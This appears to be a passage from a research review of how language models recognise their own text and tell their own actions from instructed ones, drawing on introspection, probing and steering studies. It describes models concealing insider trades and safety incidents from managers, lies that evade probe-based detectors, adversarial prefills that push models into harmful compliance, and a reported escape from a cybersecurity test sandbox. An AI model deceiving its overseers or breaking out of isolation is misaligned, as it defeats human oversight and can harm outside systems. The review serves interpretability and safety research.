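Familiarity is a poor general explanation, although some evidence supports it. All five chat models that Asvin G. and Lindsey compared were more certain of the next token in their own text than in any other model's. But if models simply rewarded unsurprising text, they should stop favouring their own when the texts have similarly low perplexity. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persisted in such cases, clearly for code and barely for medical answers. Perplexity was also almost unrelated to claims of authorship in Llama-3-8B. The strongest evidence against familiarity comes from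 Chae and colleagues, who changed only the label, which can't make the items themselves more familiar.

Some of the apparent favouritism may be ordinary error. According to *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference comes from judges being unsure on hard questions, where they make mistakes no matter who wrote the answer. This criticism doesn't affect comparisons where the same model rates the same text twice, as in the experiments on turns and labels.

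Consistency explains more of a model's leniency toward its own text than self-recognition does. A model continues the text it is given, and an assistant that has just submitted a patch seldom goes on to call it dangerous. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often left a mistake alone in their own output but corrected the identical mistake when it came from outside. On average, they missed 64.5% of the errors they were able to correct. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), appending the word "Wait" to the output reduced this failure by 89.3%. The added word makes a correction a more natural continuation, but it is unlikely to change who the model takes the author to be.

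Khullar and colleagues found a much weaker effect for other models' patches, even though these also sat in an assistant turn. This is hard to explain by consistency alone, which should have protected those patches too. The difference may arise because an on-policy patch comes right after the request that produced it. The model processes the same tokens in nearly the same context as when it wrote them, so whatever made a faulty line look right the first time will probably make it look right again. That context is missing when the patch appears in a user turn of a new conversation. On this account, familiarity and consistency would produce the effect together, without the model representing the patch as its own.

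The best evidence that models judge text differently when it is presented as their own comes from Chae and colleagues' study, which varied the labels but kept the turn and the text the same. The word "your" in Wang and Koch's prompts also suggests this, though a tendency to stay consistent with a stated answer would have the same effect. Models evidently use the distinction between self and other when they judge, but in both experiments they were told whether the item was their own. A model that has to work out authorship for itself might never use the result to judge quality.

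Ackerman and Panickssery's colouring method could test this, though none of these studies used it that way. Researchers would put a patch in a user turn, say nothing about its author, and add the "self" direction to the patch's tokens. If the model then rated the patch as safer, with the text, turn and label unchanged, a representation of authorship would be affecting its judgement. They would need to compare this with the effect of adding a random direction of equal size. They would also need to remove any part of the "self" direction that only represents good writing, because models readily claim good text as their own.

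## Checking an output against a prior intention

A model that recognises its own text by style can't tell that text from a good imitation. It could do better by recording what it was about to write and comparing this with what then appeared in its turn. This would be the closest thing in a language model to a comparator, which checks the predicted effect of a movement against the sensed one. Recent experiments suggest that some models do make such a comparison, though what they compare is less clear.

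### A word the model didn't choose

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey prefilled the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread", then asked in the next user turn, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually replied that it was an accident.

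A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" was an unlikely response, or by looking up the response it had been preparing. To test whether earlier activations mattered, Lindsey changed them without changing the text. He recorded the activations for "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average for other words, and added the resulting vector to the activations on the sentence, before the prefilled word. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

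Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. As a control, Lindsey also added the vector for an unrelated word, because any disturbance might change a model's answer. The matching vector reduced disavowals more than the unrelated one did, especially in Opus 4 and 4.1. When Lindsey added the vector after the prefill, during the question about whether the word was an accident, the model still disavowed it. So "bread" had to be active before the word appeared, not just while the model was answering.

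The injection worked best slightly over halfway through the model's layers. This suggests that the model used something more processed than the words of the sentence, though not necessarily a plan. The vector might have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so "bread" would also seem natural if the model worked out its likely response afresh. Lindsey accepts that rereading the input and recalling an intention lie on a spectrum.

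### Four criteria for introspective awareness

Lindsey counts a model's description of its own internal state as introspective awareness if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: the influence doesn't run through text the model has already produced. A model that infers from its odd replies that someone has jailbroken it fails this test.
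- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the fact about its state internally, before or while it reports it. If an injection makes a model say "love", and it happens to complete "I am thinking about" with that word, it fails.

The bread experiment is good evidence of grounding and internality, because the answer changed with the activations while the text stayed the same. The evidence for accuracy is mixed, since the model correctly disowns the prefilled word but, after the injection, claims a word it never chose. Lindsey's evidence for the fourth criterion is indirect. The question is whether the word was intended, so the model can't answer simply by repeating the active word.

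Most of the debate about these criteria concerns a different experiment in the same paper. Lindsey told models that someone might inject a "thought" into their activations. Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best setting, and production Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials that manipulated the prompt instead of the activations. Three open-weight models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart, so they may have detected only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues argue that strong introspection requires a second-order process, meaning a computation that takes as input a representation of another of the system's own computations.

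Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, reply that detecting an internal change can count as introspection if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words. They injected a concept at one of ten tokens in a fixed text and asked three models which token it was. The models were right in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing, although the researchers had selected concepts that were easy to locate. Among the models' attention heads, which retrieve information from earlier tokens, one group influenced whether a model reported a change at all, and one or two heads in a later layer helped determine which token it named.

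Attempts to reproduce the injected-thought result in other models have had mixed success. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials, though the trials used only two concepts and a compressed version of the model. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters normally denied any injection even though its activations contained clear signs of one. These signs weakened in the final layers. When the model was first given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with a 0.6% increase in false positives. Some failures may therefore occur because models detect an injection but don't report it.

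The objection about anomaly detection is weaker against a functional sense of agency than against introspection, because a comparator is itself an anomaly detector that checks outcomes against the system's own prediction. For prefills, it matters whether a model checks the text against what it had been about to write or only against what seems normal.

### Certainty about its own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for a form of recognition that doesn't depend on asking the model anything. They measured the entropy H, or uncertainty, of a model's next-token prediction in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Entropy is 0.69 nats when the prediction is split equally between two tokens, and almost 0 when the model is nearly certain of one token.

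They report that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own output than on off-policy text. The difference can be much larger, as with Llama-3.1-70B, whose median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 on web pages. But web pages also differ from chat answers in format and subject, so this comparison is weak evidence about authorship. In a stricter test, five chat models processed each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers, whether they appeared in an assistant turn, in a user turn or without any markers, and the difference was largest in the assistant turn. The base model showed almost no difference.

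Models with about 2 billion parameters hardly showed the effect, although the abstract describes it as holding "across model families and size classes". The advantage for a model's own text grew with size and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion parameters. When the researchers told all the models to talk like a pirate, each model's predictions were still most certain on its own pirate text. Within a single model, entropy was lower when the same character wrote and processed the text, and lowest when that character was the default assistant.

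Asvin G. and Lindsey tested successive versions of OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to see when the effect arises. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning rewards the model's own attempts when they pass an automatic check.

| Training so far | Entropy on own text in an assistant turn | Entropy on own text elsewhere |
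|---|---|---|
| Base model | about the same as on others' text | about the same |
| Supervised fine-tuning | lower | higher |
| DPO added | lower | lower |
| Reinforcement learning added | lower, with a wider gap | lower, with a wider gap |

The first two methods can use text that other models or people wrote, so a model can develop the effect without training on its own output. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that the effect may reinforce itself, because training makes the model more confident in assistant turns, which makes its own tokens less surprising, and this low surprise then makes it even more confident.

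### How surprise changes the next prediction

The surprise of a token is S = −ln P(token), where P is the probability that the model gave it beforehand. If software draws tokens according to the model's probabilities, the average surprise equals the entropy H. Asvin G. and Lindsey therefore measured whether a token was more surprising than expected, and how far it changed the entropy of the following prediction, H′. The relationship was roughly linear:

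(H′ − H) / H ≈ a (S − H) / H + β

The sensitivity a was similar in all conditions, but β was close to zero on web text and strongly negative in a chat. Suppose, with invented values, that H is 0.5, S is 1.0 and a is 0.3, so the token is twice as surprising as expected. Entropy rises by 30% to 0.65 if β is 0, but falls by 20% to 0.40 if β is −0.5. So in a chat, a chat model becomes more certain unless a token is very surprising.

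As described earlier, pushing the activations along the representation of surprise changed the model's uncertainty, which supports a causal role for surprise. The model also represents surprise and entropy differently in its own answers than in another model's. With the model and chat format held fixed, the directions that encoded these quantities in its own answers were nearly at right angles to those that encoded them in the other model's answers.

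None of this requires the model to represent the text as "mine". The link between surprise and entropy exists in the base model too, and a passage the model has memorized would also be unsurprising. How a model recognizes its own text remains unknown, though Asvin G. and Lindsey suspect it uses a mixture of style, character and stored plans.

### Topics fixed before the first word

In a language model, a stored plan is what most resembles an intention. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B eight vague requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and generated 50 answers to each. The chat model chose far fewer topics than the base model and gave its most common topic more often. They take this as evidence that the chat model commits to a topic before it writes its first token.

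They then prefilled the answer with a few words on a particular topic, such as "Haggis is". These words fitted the specific request to describe haggis, but after the vague request they probably conflicted with the food the model had settled on. The chat model's later text had higher entropy after the vague request in all eight cases. (One sentence in the paper says the opposite, but its chart and conclusions support this result.) The pattern reversed in the base model, perhaps because it had no settled topic and the prefill narrowed its options. The reversal makes it unlikely that vague requests simply produce less certain text.

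### Swapping what the model has stored

Asvin G. and Lindsey also asked Llama directly whether someone had prefilled its answer. In the system turn, they told Llama there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the opening. Llama answered the request, analysed its answer and then judged whether it had been prefilled.

For each token it processes, a model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which it uses to retrieve information about that token when processing later ones. The researchers overwrote the stored keys and values for the user's request with those from a different request, without changing any text.

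| Answer in the assistant turn | Stored data for the user's request | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's own choice of food | think of a food | not prefilled |
| Llama's own choice of food | describe haggis | prefilled |
| Begins with a prefill about haggis | think of a food | prefilled |
| Begins with a prefill about haggis | describe haggis | not prefilled |

The swap got Llama to label its own answer as prefilled on all eight topics, but the researchers tried it at several moments and counted a topic as a success if any of them worked. They tested the opposite change, getting Llama to label a prefilled answer as its own, on the five topics where it reliably detected short prefills. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict started between 0.56 and 0.99, then fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for chemical elements.

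They interpret the stored data as Llama's intention, which it compares with the finished answer. A simpler explanation is that Llama might be comparing the answer with the request, because the swap also changes what the user seems to have asked for. An answer about pizza is plainly wrong after a request to describe haggis. Even the opening "Haggis is" sounds natural after that request and abrupt after "think of a food", whatever Llama had planned. Lindsey's bread experiment comes closer to separating the two explanations, because the request stayed the same. But the injected vector came from the prompt "Tell me about bread", so it probably represents being asked about bread as well as being about to discuss it. This ambiguity matters for any attempt to distinguish instructed actions from self-initiated ones, since a model that follows instructions forms its plan from the request.

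### Why a model can react without reporting

The two forms of recognition in Asvin G. and Lindsey's paper use different mechanisms. Surprise affects the model's certainty at every token, whether or not anyone asks about authorship. Llama's judgment about whether it wrote a prefill depends on a comparison that it makes only when it is about to report that judgment.

One reason to think so is that the swap still changed the verdict when the researchers applied it after the answer was complete, just before the analysis. By then Llama had computed how surprising each token of the answer was, and the swap left those activations untouched. The researchers also split the effect of the swap into two parts. Restoring only the part along the directions for surprise and entropy did not change the verdict, while restoring only the remainder reproduced the full effect.

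This helps explain why perplexity was almost unrelated to claims of authorship in the smaller Llama-3-8B. In the usual account of people, the judgement of agency builds on the feeling of agency, whereas Llama's explicit judgement seems not to rely on the automatic signal.

The reasons a model gives for its verdict may be unreliable too. In one transcript, Llama correctly reported that someone had prefilled its answer about a shade of blue, and explained that the opening was more poetic than its usual tone. The swaps suggest that such verdicts depend heavily on the stored request, which Llama did not mention.

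### Detection without resistance, and the reverse

A model could also abandon a prefill, which would show that it doesn't treat the text as its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) call this resistance. The model moves away from the direction of the inserted text and back towards its usual answer. Detection means correctly stating, when asked, that someone inserted the text.

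The researchers used harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, and kept only questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring one option at the start of the answer, in the reasoning before it or in an earlier turn. When the text opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of insertions, depending on where they were. It never disowned text that nobody had tampered with. With the most helpful prompt, it detected 95% of the inserted reasoning.

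Detection and resistance came apart in 32% to 40% of Opus 4.5's trials.

| Place of the inserted text | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Reasoning before the answer | 11% | 25% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Detection and resistance depended on different features of the text. When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often but resisted it about as often as before. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text opposed the model's preference, with the odds of resistance 6.5 to 32.4 times higher when it did. The definition of resistance partly guarantees this, because a model that always gives its usual answer is counted as resisting any text that opposes that answer and following any text that supports it. Resistance alone is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises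 that it didn't write the text.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a method for finding words that a model's activations dispose it to say. When researchers prefilled a chat model's response so that it acted against its own preferences, the method found the word "but", a possible internal sign of resistance. This could be an error signal, but it may reflect disagreement with the text rather than recognition that someone else wrote it.

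Wang and colleagues replaced assistant turns in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned the replacement without being asked about it, and they did so rarely. In longer agentic transcripts, models' answers about whether they had written the messages also depended on whether the task had succeeded and on incidental formatting. For example, a software tool had left hidden tags in messages from GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that the messages weren't its own. Removing the tags considerably changed how often it said so.

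### Disowning harmful answers

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) started ten open-weight models' answers to harmful requests with prefills designed to make the models comply, then asked them Lindsey's question about accidents. Among cases where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models claimed 25.3% of the prefilled answers as intended.

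Because some models claim nearly everything they appear to have written, Nguyen and colleagues measure recognition by a difference:

recognition gap = rate of claiming normal answers − rate of claiming prefilled answers

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, at 74.1 percentage points. It claimed 86.8% of its normal answers and 12.7% of its prefilled ones. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small or negative gaps.

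The effect disappeared in three Qwen models when the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with the answer. The models denied tampering almost every time, with or without a prefill, so their gaps fell to zero. They had disowned many of the same answers when asked about intention. If both replies came from a single stored record of authorship, one would expect them to agree more often.

The models may instead judge whether the answer is something they ought to say. When they disowned an answer, they often cited policy or safety, although Qwen models more often just denied intending it. Nguyen and colleagues then edited six models to remove the direction in their activations that controls refusal, and the recognition gap fell close to zero in all six. Removing a random direction also narrowed the gap in four of them, so some of the effect may come from general damage to the models.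 The result was clearer in Gemma-3-27B, where the gap was 2.4 points after removing the refusal direction and averaged 17.6 after removing random ones.

With harmless prefills of the same length, the Qwen models' gaps nearly disappeared, so their apparent recognition depended on harmful content. The Gemma models' gaps were at least as large as before, which refusal of harmful content can't easily explain.

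Training didn't produce a general ability either. Nguyen and colleagues trained nine models to claim normal answers and disown prefilled ones. This widened the gap for every model with at least 8 billion parameters, but the improvement didn't carry over to the question about tampering. Most of the trained models also became more likely to comply with the attack.

### The comparator's parts in a language model

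These experiments supply a rough counterpart for each part of the comparator.

| Part | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|
| Intention | The topic or word the model has settled on before it answers |
| Prediction | The probabilities it gives to possible next tokens |
| Effect | The text that then appears in its turn |
| Error | The surprise of a token, or a mismatch between the stored topic and the answer |
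| Outcome of the check | A change in certainty, or a statement such as "prefilled" |

A language model's token probabilities are an imperfect counterpart to the prediction made by a person's forward model. The forward model receives its own copy of the motor command. A language model's probabilities are its prediction of the next token, but software also uses them to pick that token, and the model receives no separate copy of the pick. A token with a probability of 0.05 therefore has a surprise of about 3 nats whether the software drew it by chance or a person inserted it.

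Llama's explicit verdict also depends on comparing the output with the goal. This would be the wrong comparison in a person, whose self-attribution depends on the prediction, so the darts player who misses still knows that they threw the dart. Llama classified an answer it had generated as not its own once the stored request no longer matched it.

The largest difference is in which effect is checked. A person's comparator checks what happened to the hand or the cup, but the check in these experiments covers only the model's own text. Suppose the office assistant intends to delete a folder called "old", writes the command to delete it and finds that command in its turn. The intention and the text match, even if the folder contained the payroll. To notice the mistake, the model would have to predict the result of the command and compare its prediction with the tool turn that follows. The agents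 trained in *ENVRL* to predict their next observation learned to make this kind of prediction. But a surprising tool output wouldn't identify the cause, which could be the model's command, the user's instruction or a fault in the software. Asvin G. and Lindsey used simple questions, and they don't know how their effects would behave when a model's own text alternates with tool outputs and files.

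## Instructed and self-initiated behaviour inside language models

A language model usually forms its plan from a request, so it is often unclear how much of the plan came from the user. An action is instructed if an instruction in the context specifies it, and self-initiated otherwise.

By this definition, whether an action is instructed or self-initiated depends on what the instruction specifies, not on what triggers the action. If a user asks for a summary of the week's emails and the model also deletes a folder, the deletion would not have happened without the request, but it is self-initiated because the request did not specify it. The contrast is still a matter of degree, since a deployed assistant never acts without some system prompt or request.

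| What the instruction specifies | Request | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| The act | "Delete the folder of old drafts" | Deletes the folder |
| Only the goal | "Free up some disk space" | Deletes the folder |
| Neither | "Summarise this week's emails" | Writes the summary and deletes the folder |

How far an action counts as instructed also depends on how it is described. A model told to delete a folder may choose to erase it permanently instead of moving it to the bin, in which case only the deletion was instructed. A prompt can also imply a goal without stating it, for instance with a note that the disk is almost full.

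Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, compared such degrees directly. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played an automated trading system called Alpha that had traded on a confidential tip. Alpha's manager then asked whether non-public information had reached it. One prompt gave only the role. Another added the goal of keeping the profit and a rule that disclosure would reverse the trade. A third also supplied the tactic, which was to present the trade as the result of public analysis. Shkolnikov measured the preference for concealment as

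q = P(concealing answer) / [P(concealing answer) + P(truthful answer)]

Supplying the tactic raised q by about 48 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with supplying only the goal and the circumstances. When the models reasoned first and Shkolnikov cut off the reasoning just before they committed to an answer, the differences were still about 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen. Counting both kinds of prompt as "instructed" therefore groups together quite different behaviour.

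### Deception with and without an order

Deception is the best-studied case, because researchers want to detect lies that models tell unprompted but mostly study the ones they instruct models to tell. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B. Each system prompt described a scenario and stated a fact, and the user then asked about that fact. The instructed prompts ended with an instruction to answer honestly, to deceive by fabrication (making up false content) or to deceive by omission (leaving out relevant facts).

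The spontaneous prompts gave the model an incentive to lie without instructing it to. In one, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a failed guard on a press led to an injury, and the prompt mentions that reporting this will bring a stop-work order and heavy fines. The user then asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. The prompt doesn't specify a lie or a goal, though the mention of fines hints at a goal.

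Another model judged which spontaneous answers were deceptive. For each setting, Luikham subtracted the average activations for honest answers from those for deceptive ones, which gives a direction. The cosine measures how closely two directions u and v align:

cosine = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Over the tokens of the answer, at layer 35, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. The cosine is 1 if two directions point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and chance alone would give about 0.011 here. Squaring the cosine gives the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, which is 27% for fabrication and 19% for omission. The two settings clearly share something, but most of each direction is specific to its setting.

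At the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins, the cosines were only 0.052 and 0.008. By then, an instructed model has been told whether to deceive or be honest, but a model given only an incentive may not have settled on either. A probe predicting spontaneous deception from this token was right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Random sampling may also partly determine whether a spontaneous answer is deceptive, and no probe could predict that part in advance.

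### Why probes and steering transfer differently

Luikham also trained probes in one setting and tested them in the other. The table gives the average of their accuracy on honest answers and their accuracy on deceptive answers.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 98.0% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93.4% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 89.3% |

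Luikham suggests two reasons why probes trained on spontaneous deception transfer better. Spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, so a probe that can find them can also find obvious ones. The labels are also noisier, which may keep a probe from relying on quirks of the setting.

The asymmetry in this table is smaller than it looks, because spontaneous deception is harder for every probe to detect. Probes trained on spontaneous deception reached 98% of the best score on instructed deception, and probes trained on instructed deception reached 96% of the best score on spontaneous deception. The 89.3% accuracy is fragile, though, because it comes from the most successful choice of tokens, and with those tokens accuracy fell to 50% at layers 20 and 25.

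Probes that classify the type of deception show the asymmetry much more clearly. Those trained on spontaneous answers correctly classified all the instructed fabrications and 92% of the instructed omissions, but those trained on instructed answers correctly classified only 16% of the spontaneous fabrications and 39% of the spontaneous omissions.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found a far larger gap in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. The detector separated prompted lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9% of unprompted lies in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 2% in a 70-billion-parameter one. They caution that the missed lies were subtle, and that several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did.

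Luikham steered with directions from the last prompt token and had a model score the resulting answers for deception from 0 to 100. Steering generally transferred better from instructed to spontaneous deception than in the reverse direction.

| Direction | Applied to | Fabrication | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed, added | Spontaneous prompts | 6 → 85 | 50 → 76 |
| Spontaneous, added | Orders to be honest | 0 → 22 | 1 → 81 |
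| Instructed, subtracted | Spontaneous prompts | 6 → 1 | 50 → 17 |
| Spontaneous, subtracted | Orders to deceive | 93 → 38 | 80 → 40 |

The instructed direction's advantage is mostly in fabrication. Even on spontaneous prompts, it induced more fabrication than the spontaneous direction did (85 against 46), but the spontaneous direction induced more omission (88 against 76).

Luikham argues that the direction for instructed deception has a stronger effect because instructed deception is more explicit in the activations. The direction may also encode the order to deceive. The honest and deceptive versions of an instructed prompt describe the same scenario and differ only in the order, so subtracting the activations of one from those of the other leaves whatever the order changed. Adding that difference to a spontaneous prompt might then act like adding an order to deceive to the context. That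 would turn a spontaneous case into an instructed one, without showing that spontaneous deception uses the same mechanism.

Subtracting the instructed direction turned 96.6% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, compared with 35% for random directions. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 29 such cases. These prompts contained no order to deceive, so steering could not have worked by removing one, which seems to favour a shared mechanism for instructed and spontaneous deception. But the direction is the difference between an order to deceive and an order to be honest, so subtracting it also resembles adding an order to be honest.

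### The visible instruction as a confound

The main difficulty for any such comparison is that the instruction is part of the input. A probe may detect the wording of the order rather than whose goal the model is pursuing, as with the word "delete" in the office transcripts. Taking activations only from the model's answer does not solve this, because a language model carries information from earlier tokens into later ones. The perfect score within Luikham's instructed setting is what one would expect from a probe that detects which order the prompt contained.

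The probes trained on spontaneous deception avoid this problem because their training prompts contained no orders. Their success on instructed deception is therefore Luikham's best evidence for a shared component. But that component reflects something about deceiving. It can't also indicate whether someone ordered the deception, because a signal for that would have to differ between the two settings.

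An instruction can also change the behaviour itself. *Did you lie?* (2026) notes that a prompt to play a role may lead a model to believe the false answer it gives, in which case the answer is not a lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight published probes with personas of this kind, which assert falsehoods in character.

A better experiment would keep the wording and the action fixed and vary only whether the user or the model chose the action. Suppose there are two folders, "drafts" and "invoices", and the user tells the model to delete one of them by name and then any other folder that seems useless. The model deletes both. The user names the drafts in half of the transcripts and the invoices in the other half. The researchers train the probe on the command that deletes the drafts, which is identical in every transcript but which the user requested by name in only half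 of them.

This probe could still succeed by matching the folder's name in the command to the name in the order. An old email in the context telling a colleague to delete the other folder would make this harder. Both names would then appear in an order, but only one order would be addressed to the model. Describing the folder in the real order ("the texts we wrote in spring") instead of naming it would make matching even harder.

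Two experiments have used parts of this design. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) describes models that stick to an earlier answer more when they can see it. This effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model, with the models changing their minds in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) removed the source from the text entirely by using two models that gave the same denial of a hidden goal. The denial was a lie for the model trained to have that goal and true for the other, and a probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 99.5%. Neither experiment varies whether someone ordered an action, since the first varies the stated author of an answer and the second varies which goal a model has. But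 both show that researchers can vary the source of something while keeping the text in question the same.

### Whether an objective is the model's own

Even a probe that passed these tests would leave open whether a self-initiated action serves an objective of the model's own. Shkolnikov argues that existing deception experiments cannot show this. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training and the input determine how a model responds. Sampling affects which response appears, but does not supply an objective.
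2. An objective can therefore come from the prompt, from training, or from the surrounding software, which may keep calling the model until it finishes a task.
3. In the deception experiments that Shkolnikov examines, these sources are enough to explain the behaviour.
4. If outside sources already explain a behaviour, it is not evidence of a further objective that belongs to the model.

It follows that the experiments do not establish an objective of the model's own, and Shkolnikov knows of no other experiment that does.

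Much of the support for the third premise comes from re-examining earlier work. In an experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and others, GPT-4 played a trader, acted on an insider tip and hid this from its manager. Nobody told it to lie, but the prompt supplied the role, the pressure to perform and the tip. Zhaomin Wu and others looked for self-initiated deception in harmless puzzles about whether one person could contact another, and took lopsided errors as a sign of hidden intent. Shkolnikov replies that ordinary limits of ability could produce such errors, and that misleading the user brought the model no benefit.

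Some of Shkolnikov's own experiments test whether a model has made a choice at all. The models were told to secretly pick one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". When they were later asked to name the option, their answers were spread across all ten. The text before that question was identical in every run, so each model was in the same state each time and could not yet have made a particular choice. When the prompt stated the secret choice, the models gave it a probability of about 99.9%. These results are compatible with Asvin G. and Lindsey's finding that Llama settles on a topic before it starts to write, because a strong preference that is the same in every run can exist beforehand.

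Other experiments tested whether the models pursued the objectives they received. The goal of maximising returns increased Gemma's concealment of the tip by 12 points when concealment protected the profit and by 3 points when it forfeited the profit. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. If the models had been pursuing profit, the goal should have reduced concealment in the second case. In another test, the prompt stated that Alpha's gains were fictional and that the model would receive a separate score for its own performance. The model's score affected concealment by about 6 points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen, compared with 1 and 3 for Alpha's gains. Models may therefore treat an objective addressed to them differently from one that belongs to a character they play. Shkolnikov calls both comparisons exploratory, and the stakes in the second were unequal.

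The fourth premise is the most open to dispute, because it depends on what makes an objective a system's own. If the objective can't come from outside the system, people hardly have objectives of their own either, since theirs come from genes, upbringing and circumstances. Shkolnikov accepts that bacteria and Venus flytraps have their own objectives, on the grounds that their environment does not fully specify their internal state. But evolution supplied those objectives, much as training supplies a model's. If an objective is instead a system's own when it steadily guides behaviour across many situations, then a model's objective can be its own even though it came from training.

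The definition of a self-initiated action allows for the influence of training, so an experiment needs to rule out only an instruction in the context. This is much easier than ruling out training as well, and it allows parts of a single episode to be classified separately. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and broke into outside systems. Shkolnikov attributes their objective to the prompt and their persistence to the software that kept them running. Even so, if no instruction told the models to leave the test environment, they initiated the break-in themselves, even if the goal it served was instructed.

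### Choices and preferences outside deception

No published study outside deception research appears to compare a model's activations when a user specifies an action with its activations when it chooses the same action itself. For tool use, the nearest work is again *Telling FIBS*, in which Hollinsworth and colleagues used probes to find the steps where an agent worked on a hidden task that its user had not requested. The probes did this very well, but the researchers had told the agents to carry out the hidden task, so both tasks were instructed.

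In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026), five models chose between two tasks and then carried out their choice. When their choice was consistent, they had rated the chosen task 12 points higher for motivation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The experiment has no condition in which the researchers assign the same task, which is the only addition it would need to compare instructed with self-initiated behaviour.

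In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) compared free choice with instruction in GPT-4o, but measured only its behaviour. They used a classic procedure from research on cognitive dissonance, in which people who write an essay against their own views shift towards the essay's position, mainly if they believe they chose to write it. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rated him. In one condition they told it which essay to write, and in the other they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful.

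Essays the model was told to write shifted the ratings by 0.95 standard deviations in the positive direction and 0.81 in the negative, compared with a neutral essay. When the model was given a nominal choice, the shifts were about a third larger, at 1.24 and 1.09. Differences in essay quality, as rated by another model, did not explain the larger shifts.

Critics called the result a context-window effect, meaning that earlier text influences later text. Lehr and colleagues, in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), reject this and present new data. In the original study, they had argued that such an effect should not depend on whether the model was given a choice. That is true of the essay's influence, but the offer of a choice is also text in the context. A model that has learned from human writing may continue "you can freely choose" differently from a demand, without representing the essay as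 its own decision. The model also had little real choice, because the prompt indicated which essay the researchers wanted.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between thousands of pairs of tasks, and trained a probe to predict from a model's activations how much it favoured each task. When they changed the preferences with prompts such as "you adore cheese", changes in the probe's scores for the affected tasks correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95.

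The probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 lower than harmless ones by default, but 1.15 higher when a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona. To check whether the wording of the conversation could explain this reversal, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the output of a separate program that only encodes text. The second probe still scored harmful tasks lower than harmless ones under the evil persona. Studies of instructed actions could use the same check, though it isn't foolproof, because the second probe did reverse its ranking of true and false statements after the instruction "you must lie".

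In Gemma, pushing the activations along the probe's direction moved the chance of choosing a given task from about 1% to 99%. The same direction also worked under six other personas, so Gemma seems to use much the same representation for its default preferences and those supplied by a prompt. This makes the direction a poor candidate for identifying whose preference is represented, since it mostly reflects what the current persona favours.

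The overlap has limits. Steering along the direction had no comparable effect in Qwen, and probes did not transfer between the default assistant and a version that further training had made sadistic. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* similarly found that models represent a trait such as assertiveness differently under different personas.

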